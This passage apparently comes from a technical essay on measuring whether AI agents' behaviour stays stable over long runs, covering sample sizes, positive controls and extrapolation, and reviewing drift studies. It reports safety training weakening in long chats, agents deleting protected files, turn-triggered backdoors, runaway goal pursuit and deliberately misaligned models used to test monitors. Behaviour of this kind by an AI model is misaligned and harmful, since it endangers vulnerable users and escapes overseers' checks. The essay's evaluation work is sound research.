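| Show that a 90% rate falls by less than 5 points, if it does not change | 450 |
| Show that a 90% rate falls by less than 5 points, if it really falls by 2 | 1,340 |

With 100 runs at each depth, the evaluator has about a 27% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Halving the margin of an equivalence test quadruples the number of runs needed, and a small real change can triple it, as the last two rows show. The runs must be independent, so ten forks of one run do not count as ten.

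Probing the same runs at both depths can reduce the number of runs needed, which then depends on how often a run's two answers disagree. If the agent asks 90% of the time at both depths and the answers are unrelated, they will disagree in 18% of runs. If they disagree in only 10%, the evaluator needs about 340 runs for a five-point margin instead of 620 at each depth.

Singh's tables for paired tests like this understate the required sample sizes. For 80% power, they use a z-value of 0.84 where a two-sided equivalence test needs 1.28, so a model with no true change would pass only 60% of the time. For a typical comparison on MMLU, a set of exam questions, Singh calculates that a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions, but the correct figure is about 3,000.

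An evaluator who wants to claim that ten behaviours are all stable doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because all ten tests have to pass. However, if the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a completely stable agent would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1.8 times as many runs.

### When nothing bad happens

An evaluator may see no cases of a rare and serious act. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Surgeons use this 3/n rule for complications they have not yet seen, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples larger than 30.

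If the shared-drive agent never deletes a protected file in 300 runs, the 95% upper limit on its deletion rate is about 1%. A company that starts 10,000 such runs a month could still lose protected files in 100 of them. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the evaluator would need 30,000 runs without a deletion.

The upper limit on the true violation rate is often higher at the greatest depth, because fewer runs get that far. If only 90 of the 300 runs reach step 500 and the judge finds no violations in them, the true rate there could still be as high as about 3.3%. This figure doesn't account for the possibility that the surviving runs are on easier tasks. If the judge catches only 40% of violations at step 500, the limit rises to about 8%.

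Finding no violations at two depths is also weak evidence that the policy is stationary. Suppose the true violation rate is zero in the first 100 steps and 3% at step 500. If the judge catches only 40% of violations, the evaluator still has about a one-in-three chance of seeing none in 90 runs tested at step 500. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

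### Positive controls

Poor measurement can help an agent pass an equivalence test. In the earlier example, the true violation rate doubled from 20% to 40%, but the judge reported violations in 16% of runs at both depths because its detection rate fell. With more runs, this agent would pass even more convincingly.

Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. Finding a difference is evidence that a trial has this ability. But the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) warns that two drugs can look similar either because both worked in the trial or because neither did. An effective drug and a less effective one can also look alike if patients don't take their pills.

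An evaluator can check a stationarity test's sensitivity with a positive control, an agent whose behaviour is known to change at a set depth. For the shared drive, the evaluator could use simulated files and have the software replace one in nine of the agent's questions with a deletion from step 250 onwards, which would lower the rate of asking from 90% to 80%. With 620 runs at each depth, a working test would detect this drop almost every time. If the test detects no change, something is wrong with the probes, the judge or the analysis, and a pass by the real agent is only weak evidence that its policy stays the same. Nothing shown to the judge should reveal which runs are controls.

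A control that stopped asking completely would show only that the test can detect a collapse. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows why it matters how much the control differs. The paper compared ways of routing text through the parts of a language model, measuring performance by the model's loss, or prediction error. Only five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, but all ten were with margins of 0.03 and 0.05. A further design, included as a control because it was known to differ, had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the others (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). The measurements were precise enough to detect this difference, but the whole interval is below 0.05, so the control would also have passed as equivalent with the widest margin.

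The evaluator should also vary the step at which the planted change occurs. A change at step 490 tests whether the last probe, at step 500, can detect it. A lapse from step 250 to step 300 would show that probes at steps 5, 100 and 500 can miss a temporary change.

Developers already use controls of this kind to test monitoring systems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends building deliberately misaligned models and checking whether the monitoring detects them, and reports that Anthropic does this. Such models may behave more realistically than an agent altered by software, but the evaluator knows less precisely when and how much their behaviour will change.

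### Beyond the tested depth

More runs give a more precise estimate at the depths tested, but runs that stop at step 500, however many there are, provide no evidence by themselves about step 501. Two policies could give every action the same probability up to step 500 and differ completely afterwards. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to change their behaviour at a set turn, whatever the user writes.

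A sudden change can also be unintended. If the software compacts the context at 160,000 tokens, a test that stops at 150,000 will not include a compaction. The customer service agent described earlier, whose safety collapsed at round 60, would have passed a test of 50 rounds.

A claim about greater depths therefore needs an assumption about how behaviour continues. Drug companies face a similar problem when they want to give a medicine a longer shelf life than they have tested. FDA's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004) allows them to propose up to twice the tested period, but no more than 12 months beyond it, and only in the most favourable cases. A medicine kept at room temperature qualifies only if it shows no significant change under harsher storage conditions. According to the guidance, data can confirm the assumed pattern of change only within the tested period, so companies must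 check the longer shelf life with later measurements. GMP Publishing reports that the international body behind the guidance adopted a new stability guideline in November 2026, so these limits may change.

Evaluators should not apply the factor of two to agents. The FDA can assume that many chemical properties of a medicine change at a steady rate in storage, but there is no comparable rule for agents. The requirement to verify the extrapolation later still applies.

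A flat trend gives some support for extrapolating to later steps, but less than it may seem to on a plot. Suppose the evaluator tests 200 separate runs at each of steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and the agent asks 90% of the time at each of these steps. If the true trend is a straight line, the 95% interval for the rate is 90% ± 3 points at step 500, ± 9 points at step 1,000 and about ± 22 points at step 2,000 (though no rate can exceed 100%). These intervals don't account for a trend that bends or breaks.

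Evaluators can extrapolate more reliably when they know what causes a change. If the evaluator finds that the agent stops asking only when compaction removes the instruction, the developer can make the software restore it after each compaction. The evaluator can then force 50 compactions in a fairly short run and check that the agent still asks. If a long deployment would have about 50 compactions, this tests the known cause directly, though other causes could still appear in the longer run. A simpler solution is to start a fresh agent every 500 steps, so that no context exceeds the tested depth. The evaluator would still have to test any memory files that pass from one agent to the next.

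Another approach is to measure how well short tests have predicted longer ones. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose comparing an agent's success rate on a full task with the rate predicted from matched short stages. The horizon residual is the logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate. If an agent completes each of ten stages 98% of the time when tested on them separately, the predicted rate for the full task is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, assuming failures are independent. If the agent completes only 60% of full tasks, the residual is ln(0.82/0.60) ≈ 0.31. A residual near zero for tasks of 5, 10 and 20 stages would be some reason to trust a prediction for 40. Peng and colleagues stress that the residual measures the mismatch but does not identify its cause.

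The most direct evidence comes from testing the agent on runs longer than the evaluator expects in deployment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends stress tests that increase the length of runs and record the number of steps before the first violation. Evaluators should base the expected length on the longest runs in deployment, not the average. If one run in a thousand exceeds 2,000 steps, a company with 10,000 runs a month will have about ten such runs.

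That length can rise quickly with new models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that evaluators who limit steps and tokens implicitly assume that a larger budget would barely change the result. This was often true of older models, which stopped making progress early. Since November 2025, it has appeared not to hold for cybersecurity tasks, where recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. This evidence is about ability, but a test that ends too early to show what an agent can do in a long run also can't show how it would behave in one.

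### OpenAI's long-running model

Short tests can miss unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model developed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

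OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer, which suggests that forgotten instructions caused some of the failures. But OpenAI gives no rates and describes no comparison at equal length. The failures could therefore come from the content of the long runs or the greater number of chances to fail, rather than from a change in policy as the runs went on.

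OpenAI reported no serious breach of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. Without the number and length of the runs, a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious breaches.

The company concluded that evaluations should match the mix and length of runs in deployment. For the shared drive, the evaluator could take run lengths from the company's logs and include the longest runs in the test. If the longest tested run is 1,000 steps, the developer can stop deployed runs there and raise the limit only after testing longer ones.

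## Reported cases of behaviour changing in long interactions

Most reports of behaviour changing in long interactions compare the end of an interaction with its start. This comparison can show that a model's behaviour changed, but not whether length or content caused the change. Some of the studies below included a control that helps separate the two causes. In others, the published numbers allow a rough separation that the researchers did not attempt.

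### Persona change in coding sessions

If a user asks a coding assistant for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, it will often reply that it has no preferences. Ding and colleagues found that the same model may answer "Python" when its context contains a long coding session. A judge model scored such answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the answer showed an assistant's usual caution.

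Each fork of the real session had a counterpart that replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same character count and turn structure. On five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same after both. On factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested scored the same in both contexts. Because the two contexts were equally long, the session's content caused the gaps on the coding questions.

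In a larger test with Claude Sonnet 5 and 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.17 points. Shuffling the session or substituting an unrelated one changed the scores by less than 0.02 points, so the gap seems to depend on agent work in general rather than on the particular session or its order.

The gap also appeared early. The table shows its size at several steps of the first session, and most entries have a margin of error of about 0.3 to 0.5 points.

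| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

Across the 57 sessions, the gap was 0.04 points smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. But the model was given only a window of about 30,000 characters, so later snapshots did not have longer contexts. When Ding and colleagues used complete histories instead, the gap changed by 0.01 points from start to end, with a 95% interval (−0.17 to 0.18) wide enough to include a doubling of the average gap.

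The filler, a meaningless Latin-style text, also seems to have changed the answers. In the larger test, answers after real sessions scored 0.68 points below answers with no earlier context, but only 0.20 points below answers after filler. If both figures cover the same cases, the filler accounts for 0.48 points, or about 70% of the total drop. The cause could be the filler's length, its lack of meaning, or the presence of any earlier conversation, and separating these explanations would require a test with much shorter filler.

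The size of the gap also depends on the judge, and the average across five judges was only 0.04 points. The test that asked for a single shell command needed no judge. In that test, the four Claude models followed the requested format 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. This included Opus 4.1, even though its persona score had not changed. Its replies were typically 7 to 10 times as long after real sessions as after filler.

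Newer models differ widely. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a gap of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Newer models also often followed strict output formats almost perfectly, so the shell-command result may not apply to them.

Research on ordinary conversation also suggests that the topic affects how much a model's behaviour changes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises work by Lu and others on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to its usual persona. Models moved away from that persona particularly in conversations about their own nature or with vulnerable users.

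### One goal pursued without limit

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini manage simple simulations for 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep two quantities near 100. Both moved up and down at random, and at each step the model chose how much to add to each. It could not subtract, so when a quantity was too high, the right action was to add nothing. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but when a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference.

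In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both quantities well for 41 steps. It then kept adding to the second one, which ended 227 units above its target. In another run, the model made most additions five units larger than the one before. At step 99 it added 325 units, which gained it 325 points but led to a penalty of about 110,000.

In another simulation, the model could collect up to ten units per step, divided between two goods, and was rewarded for keeping the totals balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku collected only the first good from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other.

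These failures began when the context window was far from full, so running out of context does not explain them. The number of steps alone does not explain them either. Both models mostly succeeded for all 100 steps when they had only one quantity to keep near its target, although that task is also easier.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied patterns in their own earlier actions. This would resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, but it remains a hypothesis. The number of actions to copy increased as the history grew longer, and no run had an edited history to separate the two.

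Pihlakas and Kuriakose emphasise that failures often followed a long period of good behaviour. A constant risk of failure at each step would also produce that pattern. If the risk were 2% per step, about half of the runs would still be going well after 34 steps. In the published excerpts, failures begin anywhere from step 6 to step 67. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these excerpts to illustrate types of failure and did not report how many runs failed.

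These simulations would make a controlled test easy, because the model can choose well from the current readings alone. An evaluator could take the situation at step 60 of a failed run, delete the history, and ask the model for the next action. If the model adds nothing to the quantity that is too high, something in the history caused the failure. Replacing the deleted history with an equally long one made up of sensible actions would then show whether the length of the history matters.

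### Vending-Bench and the full context window

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens in total. The agent saw at most the last 30,000 tokens of its history at a time, though it could save notes.

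Even the best models had runs that went badly wrong, usually after a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier would confirm a delivery date, and the agent would try to restock the machine on the morning of that day, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, the agent looked for some larger problem instead of waiting a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In another, o3-mini started writing its tool commands as ordinary text and continued for about 1,300 messages.

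Backlund and Petersson checked whether a growing context could explain these failures by comparing the average day each model's sales stopped with the average day its 30,000-token memory filled up.

| Model | Memory full | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | Day 52 | Day 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 33 | Day 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |

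Across all nine models, the correlation between the two days was 0.167, which they took as evidence that growing input length alone does not explain the failures. This evidence is weak because the correlation rises to 0.81 when one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is excluded. Even a correlation that high would not show that a full memory causes failures. An agent that uses few messages per simulated day will reach a later date before either event happens, so the two days would tend to rise together regardless.

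The order of events is better evidence that growth in the context can't be the whole explanation. After day 51, the amount of text Claude 3.5 Sonnet received stopped growing, yet the agent typically kept selling for another 51 days. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually stopped selling long before its memory was full. A long context could still make each misunderstanding more likely.

Backlund and Petersson also varied GPT-4o mini's memory size. Agents with larger memories did worse, which might be an effect of length. But a 60,000-token memory also contains more old events and mistakes than a 10,000-token one, and they did only five runs at each size.

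These results don't show that agents became more likely to misread a delivery as a run went on. Each order was another chance to make that mistake, and agents rarely recovered from it, so failures would accumulate even if the error rate stayed constant. Average activity fell partly because runs ended, so a plot of it would also be misleading.

These results are from models available in early 2025. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer business simulations, including Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year. It also points out that it is hard to tell from final outcomes alone why an agent succeeded or failed. An evaluator could test whether an agent's policy stays the same by creating the same late delivery on day 10 and day 300 and comparing the agent's responses.

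### Changes of opinion after reading and debate

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after they read a text or talked with another model. GPT-5 gave a different answer in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4 changed its answer to 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts.

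AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of Geng's research, describes Grok 4 as having been "trained" on 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. In the experiment, the text was only in the model's context, so the effect would not carry over to a new chat without it.

The direction of the changes is good evidence that the content of the texts affected the answers. Answers tended to become more conservative after conservative texts and more progressive after progressive ones, and length alone could not produce opposite changes.

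However, the headline percentages count changes in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% of its answers after reading, but the net movement towards the view in the text was only 4.5 percentage points, so roughly 11% of answers moved towards the text and 7% moved away. Some models may answer differently when asked twice. The study could have measured this by asking again after an equally long text about something unrelated, but it had no such control.

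In a smaller experiment to test the effect of length, Geng and colleagues gave the models only the sentences in each text that were most relevant to a question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after the full text, 90% after 50 sentences and 76.7% after ten. A short extract was therefore almost as effective as the whole text, at least for this model and this set of questions.

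Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases after 200 of the relevant sentences were masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than particular facts about the topic. The unmasked text of a conservative book is still conservative, so this result is not evidence that length caused the change.

The experiment also varied how much the models read, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. More reading generally led to more changes with conservative texts, while with progressive texts changes came early or not at all. Models that read more also saw more arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the added arguments. The conversations have the same limitation. In them, the models' stated opinions changed within the first few rounds, while their choices of action continued to change.

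*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) assigned each agent a side on a policy issue and measured its position over repeated rounds. It included a control that the debates lacked, in which agents received no input from other agents. In that control, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds, on all five models tested. When agents discussed the issue, those running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their sides, while those running on GPT-4.1 did not. The number of rounds alone therefore did not change the agents' positions, although discussion presumably also adds more text per round.

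In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), identical agents received the same instructions, and some then interacted for 30 rounds. The interaction changed their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire by about 0.18 points per trait on the answer scale. The comparison agents had no rounds, so either the length of the interaction or its content could have caused the change.

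*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compares conversations in which users revised their requests with conversations that had the same number of turns but no revisions. The messages were similar in length, averaging 14,600 and 13,200 characters respectively. For most kinds of task, Qwen3.5-122B did much better when the requests stayed the same, which suggests that the outdated requests caused most of the drop in performance.

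Mathematics was an exception. The model solved 20 of 21 problems when it received everything in one message, and 14 of 21 in both kinds of conversation, so the whole loss appeared even without a change of mind. The explanation given is that the model committed to an answer too early, as in the snowball problem above. That would be an effect of receiving the problem in pieces rather than of the conversation's length.

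### Safeguards in long chats

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the model might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal thoughts, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. The weights do not change during a chat, so "degrade" can only describe the model's behaviour.

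OpenAI published no failure rates by conversation length and described no control. The user's messages may have become more insistent in these conversations, and the model's earlier replies may have influenced later ones. A longer conversation also has more chances for at least one failure. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem occurs, but it does not identify the cause.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's later claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. Without a figure for short conversations of equal difficulty, readers can't tell whether length still affected reliability.

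A further update followed in May 2026. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported these increases in safe responses on tests of difficult cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the rates before the update. If the 50% is a relative increase, the rate could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would mean very different levels of safety.

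The update mainly addresses the content of conversations. OpenAI trained the model to recognise when something earlier in a conversation changes the meaning of a later request. For example, a question about medicine doses may be harmless alone but dangerous after the user has described suicidal thoughts. Those thoughts belong in the situation summary s, and it would be a mistake for the model to give the same answer with and without them.

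OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant facts into a later chat, to address risks that emerge across several conversations. Without them, a model that handles long contexts well could still fail in the later chat, even if that chat is only a few messages long, because it has no access to the earlier warning. The summaries supply the missing information, much like restoring an instruction that compaction removed.

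The gains in single long conversations are harder to classify. The model might have become better at recognising warning signs at any distance, or better at using information from far back in its context. An evaluator could test this by giving the model the same warning and later request, separated by either 5 or 200 neutral messages. Equal improvement in both versions would mean that the update improved the recognition of risk, while improvement mostly in the longer version would mean that it reduced a length effect.

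The 2026 tests also concern a somewhat different failure from the one OpenAI described in 2025. In OpenAI's example, the user stated the danger openly and the model responded well at first, whereas the tests cover risk that becomes clear only gradually. Better results on the tests therefore do not necessarily mean that the model will keep giving safe answers when a user repeats an explicit statement of danger over hundreds of messages.

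*DelusionEval* comes closer to the necessary comparison by varying how many earlier messages a chatbot sees. For each larger number of messages, the researchers kept only replies from conversations that were long enough. If the baseline also includes replies from shorter conversations, some of the measured effect could come from differences between people who have short chats and people who have long ones.

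### Evidence that drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue that drift in conversations settles at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They compared three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to GPT-4.1. At each turn, both the tested model and GPT-4.1 received the same history. The measure of drift was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next piece of text,

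Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) · log[qₜ(y)/pₜ(y)],

where qₜ(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a continuation y, and pₜ(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions.

Because both models receive the same history, the divergence does not count a change as drift when the conversation justifies a new response and both models adapt to it. But the measure compares a model with GPT-4.1, not with its own earlier behaviour. Suppose both models ask before 90% of deletions at the start and 50% at the end. The divergence is zero both times, although both models have changed. If only GPT-4.1 changed, the divergence would rise from 0 to 0.37 and the stable model would appear to drift.

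The results are still evidence against rapid, accelerating drift. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage in a formal style while the user asked for an increasingly informal one. The divergence fluctuated over eight turns but did not keep growing. In τ-bench, where the tested models played the customers, the divergence also stayed within a fairly narrow range. Another model's ratings of the tested models' replies were stable or improved slightly.

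The argument that some force pulls the models back to a stable level is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted the change from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ + noise,

and interpreted a negative b as a restoring force. But b is also negative for random fluctuations around a fixed average, because an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one. If successive values are completely unrelated, b is −1. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which would mean that deviations from the stable level grow by 44% each turn and switch direction. With only eight turns, such estimates are very uncertain.

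Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 helped on average in τ-bench, lowering the divergence by 6% to 12% and raising the average rating of Llama 3.1 70B from 2.69 to 3.42 out of 5. Results were mixed in the rewriting task, where the estimated stable level fell for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

A reminder can improve an assistant's behaviour without reversing whatever caused it to change. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that restated the assistant's persona and gave an example of a brief reply. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated subjects, such as converting units, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16. Some of the improvement therefore came from the structured interruption itself, whatever its subject. *Drift No More?* did not compare its reminders with unrelated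 exchanges.

The levelling off in these conversations agrees with the coding sessions, where most of the persona change appeared early. It is also compatible with reports of sudden failures, because an average can stay level while a few runs go badly wrong. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, which is too short to test what happens after hundreds of steps.

*Agent Drift* gives a much more pessimistic picture, based on Rath's simulation of 847 workflows with behaviour modelled on GPT-4 and two Claude models. In the simulation, drift began after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated. The success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions rather than observations of agents, so they can't show how often or how quickly real agents drift.

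The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classified systems as drifting using a score that includes how often humans intervene and how often agents agree with each other. This definition made it likely that drifting systems would have more human interventions and more conflicts between agents, as Rath found.

### The cases by clock, control and verdict

The last five rows are cases from earlier sections.

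| Case | Clock | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in coding sessions, Ding and colleagues | Steps | Filler of equal length; shuffled and unrelated sessions | Content effect that appears early; a length effect is possible in the rest of the change from a fresh chat |
| Goals pursued without limit, Pihlakas and Kuriakose | Steps | None that separates length from content | Neither separately |
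| Failing vending businesses, Backlund and Petersson | Simulated days and tokens | Date when memory fills; three memory sizes | A growing context is not the whole cause; otherwise neither separately |
| Opinions after reading, Geng and colleagues | Tokens | Texts with opposite views; short extracts | Content effect |
| Opinions after debate, Geng and colleagues | Rounds | No unrelated conversation of equal length | Neither separately |
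| Assigned opinions, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | Rounds | Same task without input from other agents | Content effect; no change from rounds alone |
| Personality answers, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* | Rounds | Same instructions but no interaction | Neither separately |
| Revised requests, *When Users Change Their Minds* | Turns | Equal number of turns without revisions | Content effect on most tasks; in mathematics, a loss without revisions |
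| Safeguards in long chats, OpenAI in 2025 | Messages | None reported | Neither separately |
| Update for gradual risk, OpenAI in 2026 | Messages and separate chats | None reported for length | Treats missing content across chats; unclear within one chat |
| Divergence from GPT-4.1, *Drift No More?* | Turns | Both models see the same history | No continuing growth over about ten turns |
| Simulated workflows, *Agent Drift* | Simulated interactions | Simulated comparison groups | No evidence about real agents |
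| Errors in a running total, Sinha and colleagues | Turns | Equal length with different shares of errors | Content effect; weaker evidence of a length effect |
| Goal drift in trading, Arike and colleagues | Steps and tokens | Repeated token; random strings; emptied context | Token count explains little; imitation is unproven |
| Refusals with padding, Hadeliya and colleagues | Tokens | Several kinds and positions of padding | Changes with added length, but the kind of padding matters |
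| Research constraints in DriftBench, Kruthof | Turns | Turns that contain only "Continue." | Content effect on average |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Length of run | None reported | Neither separately |
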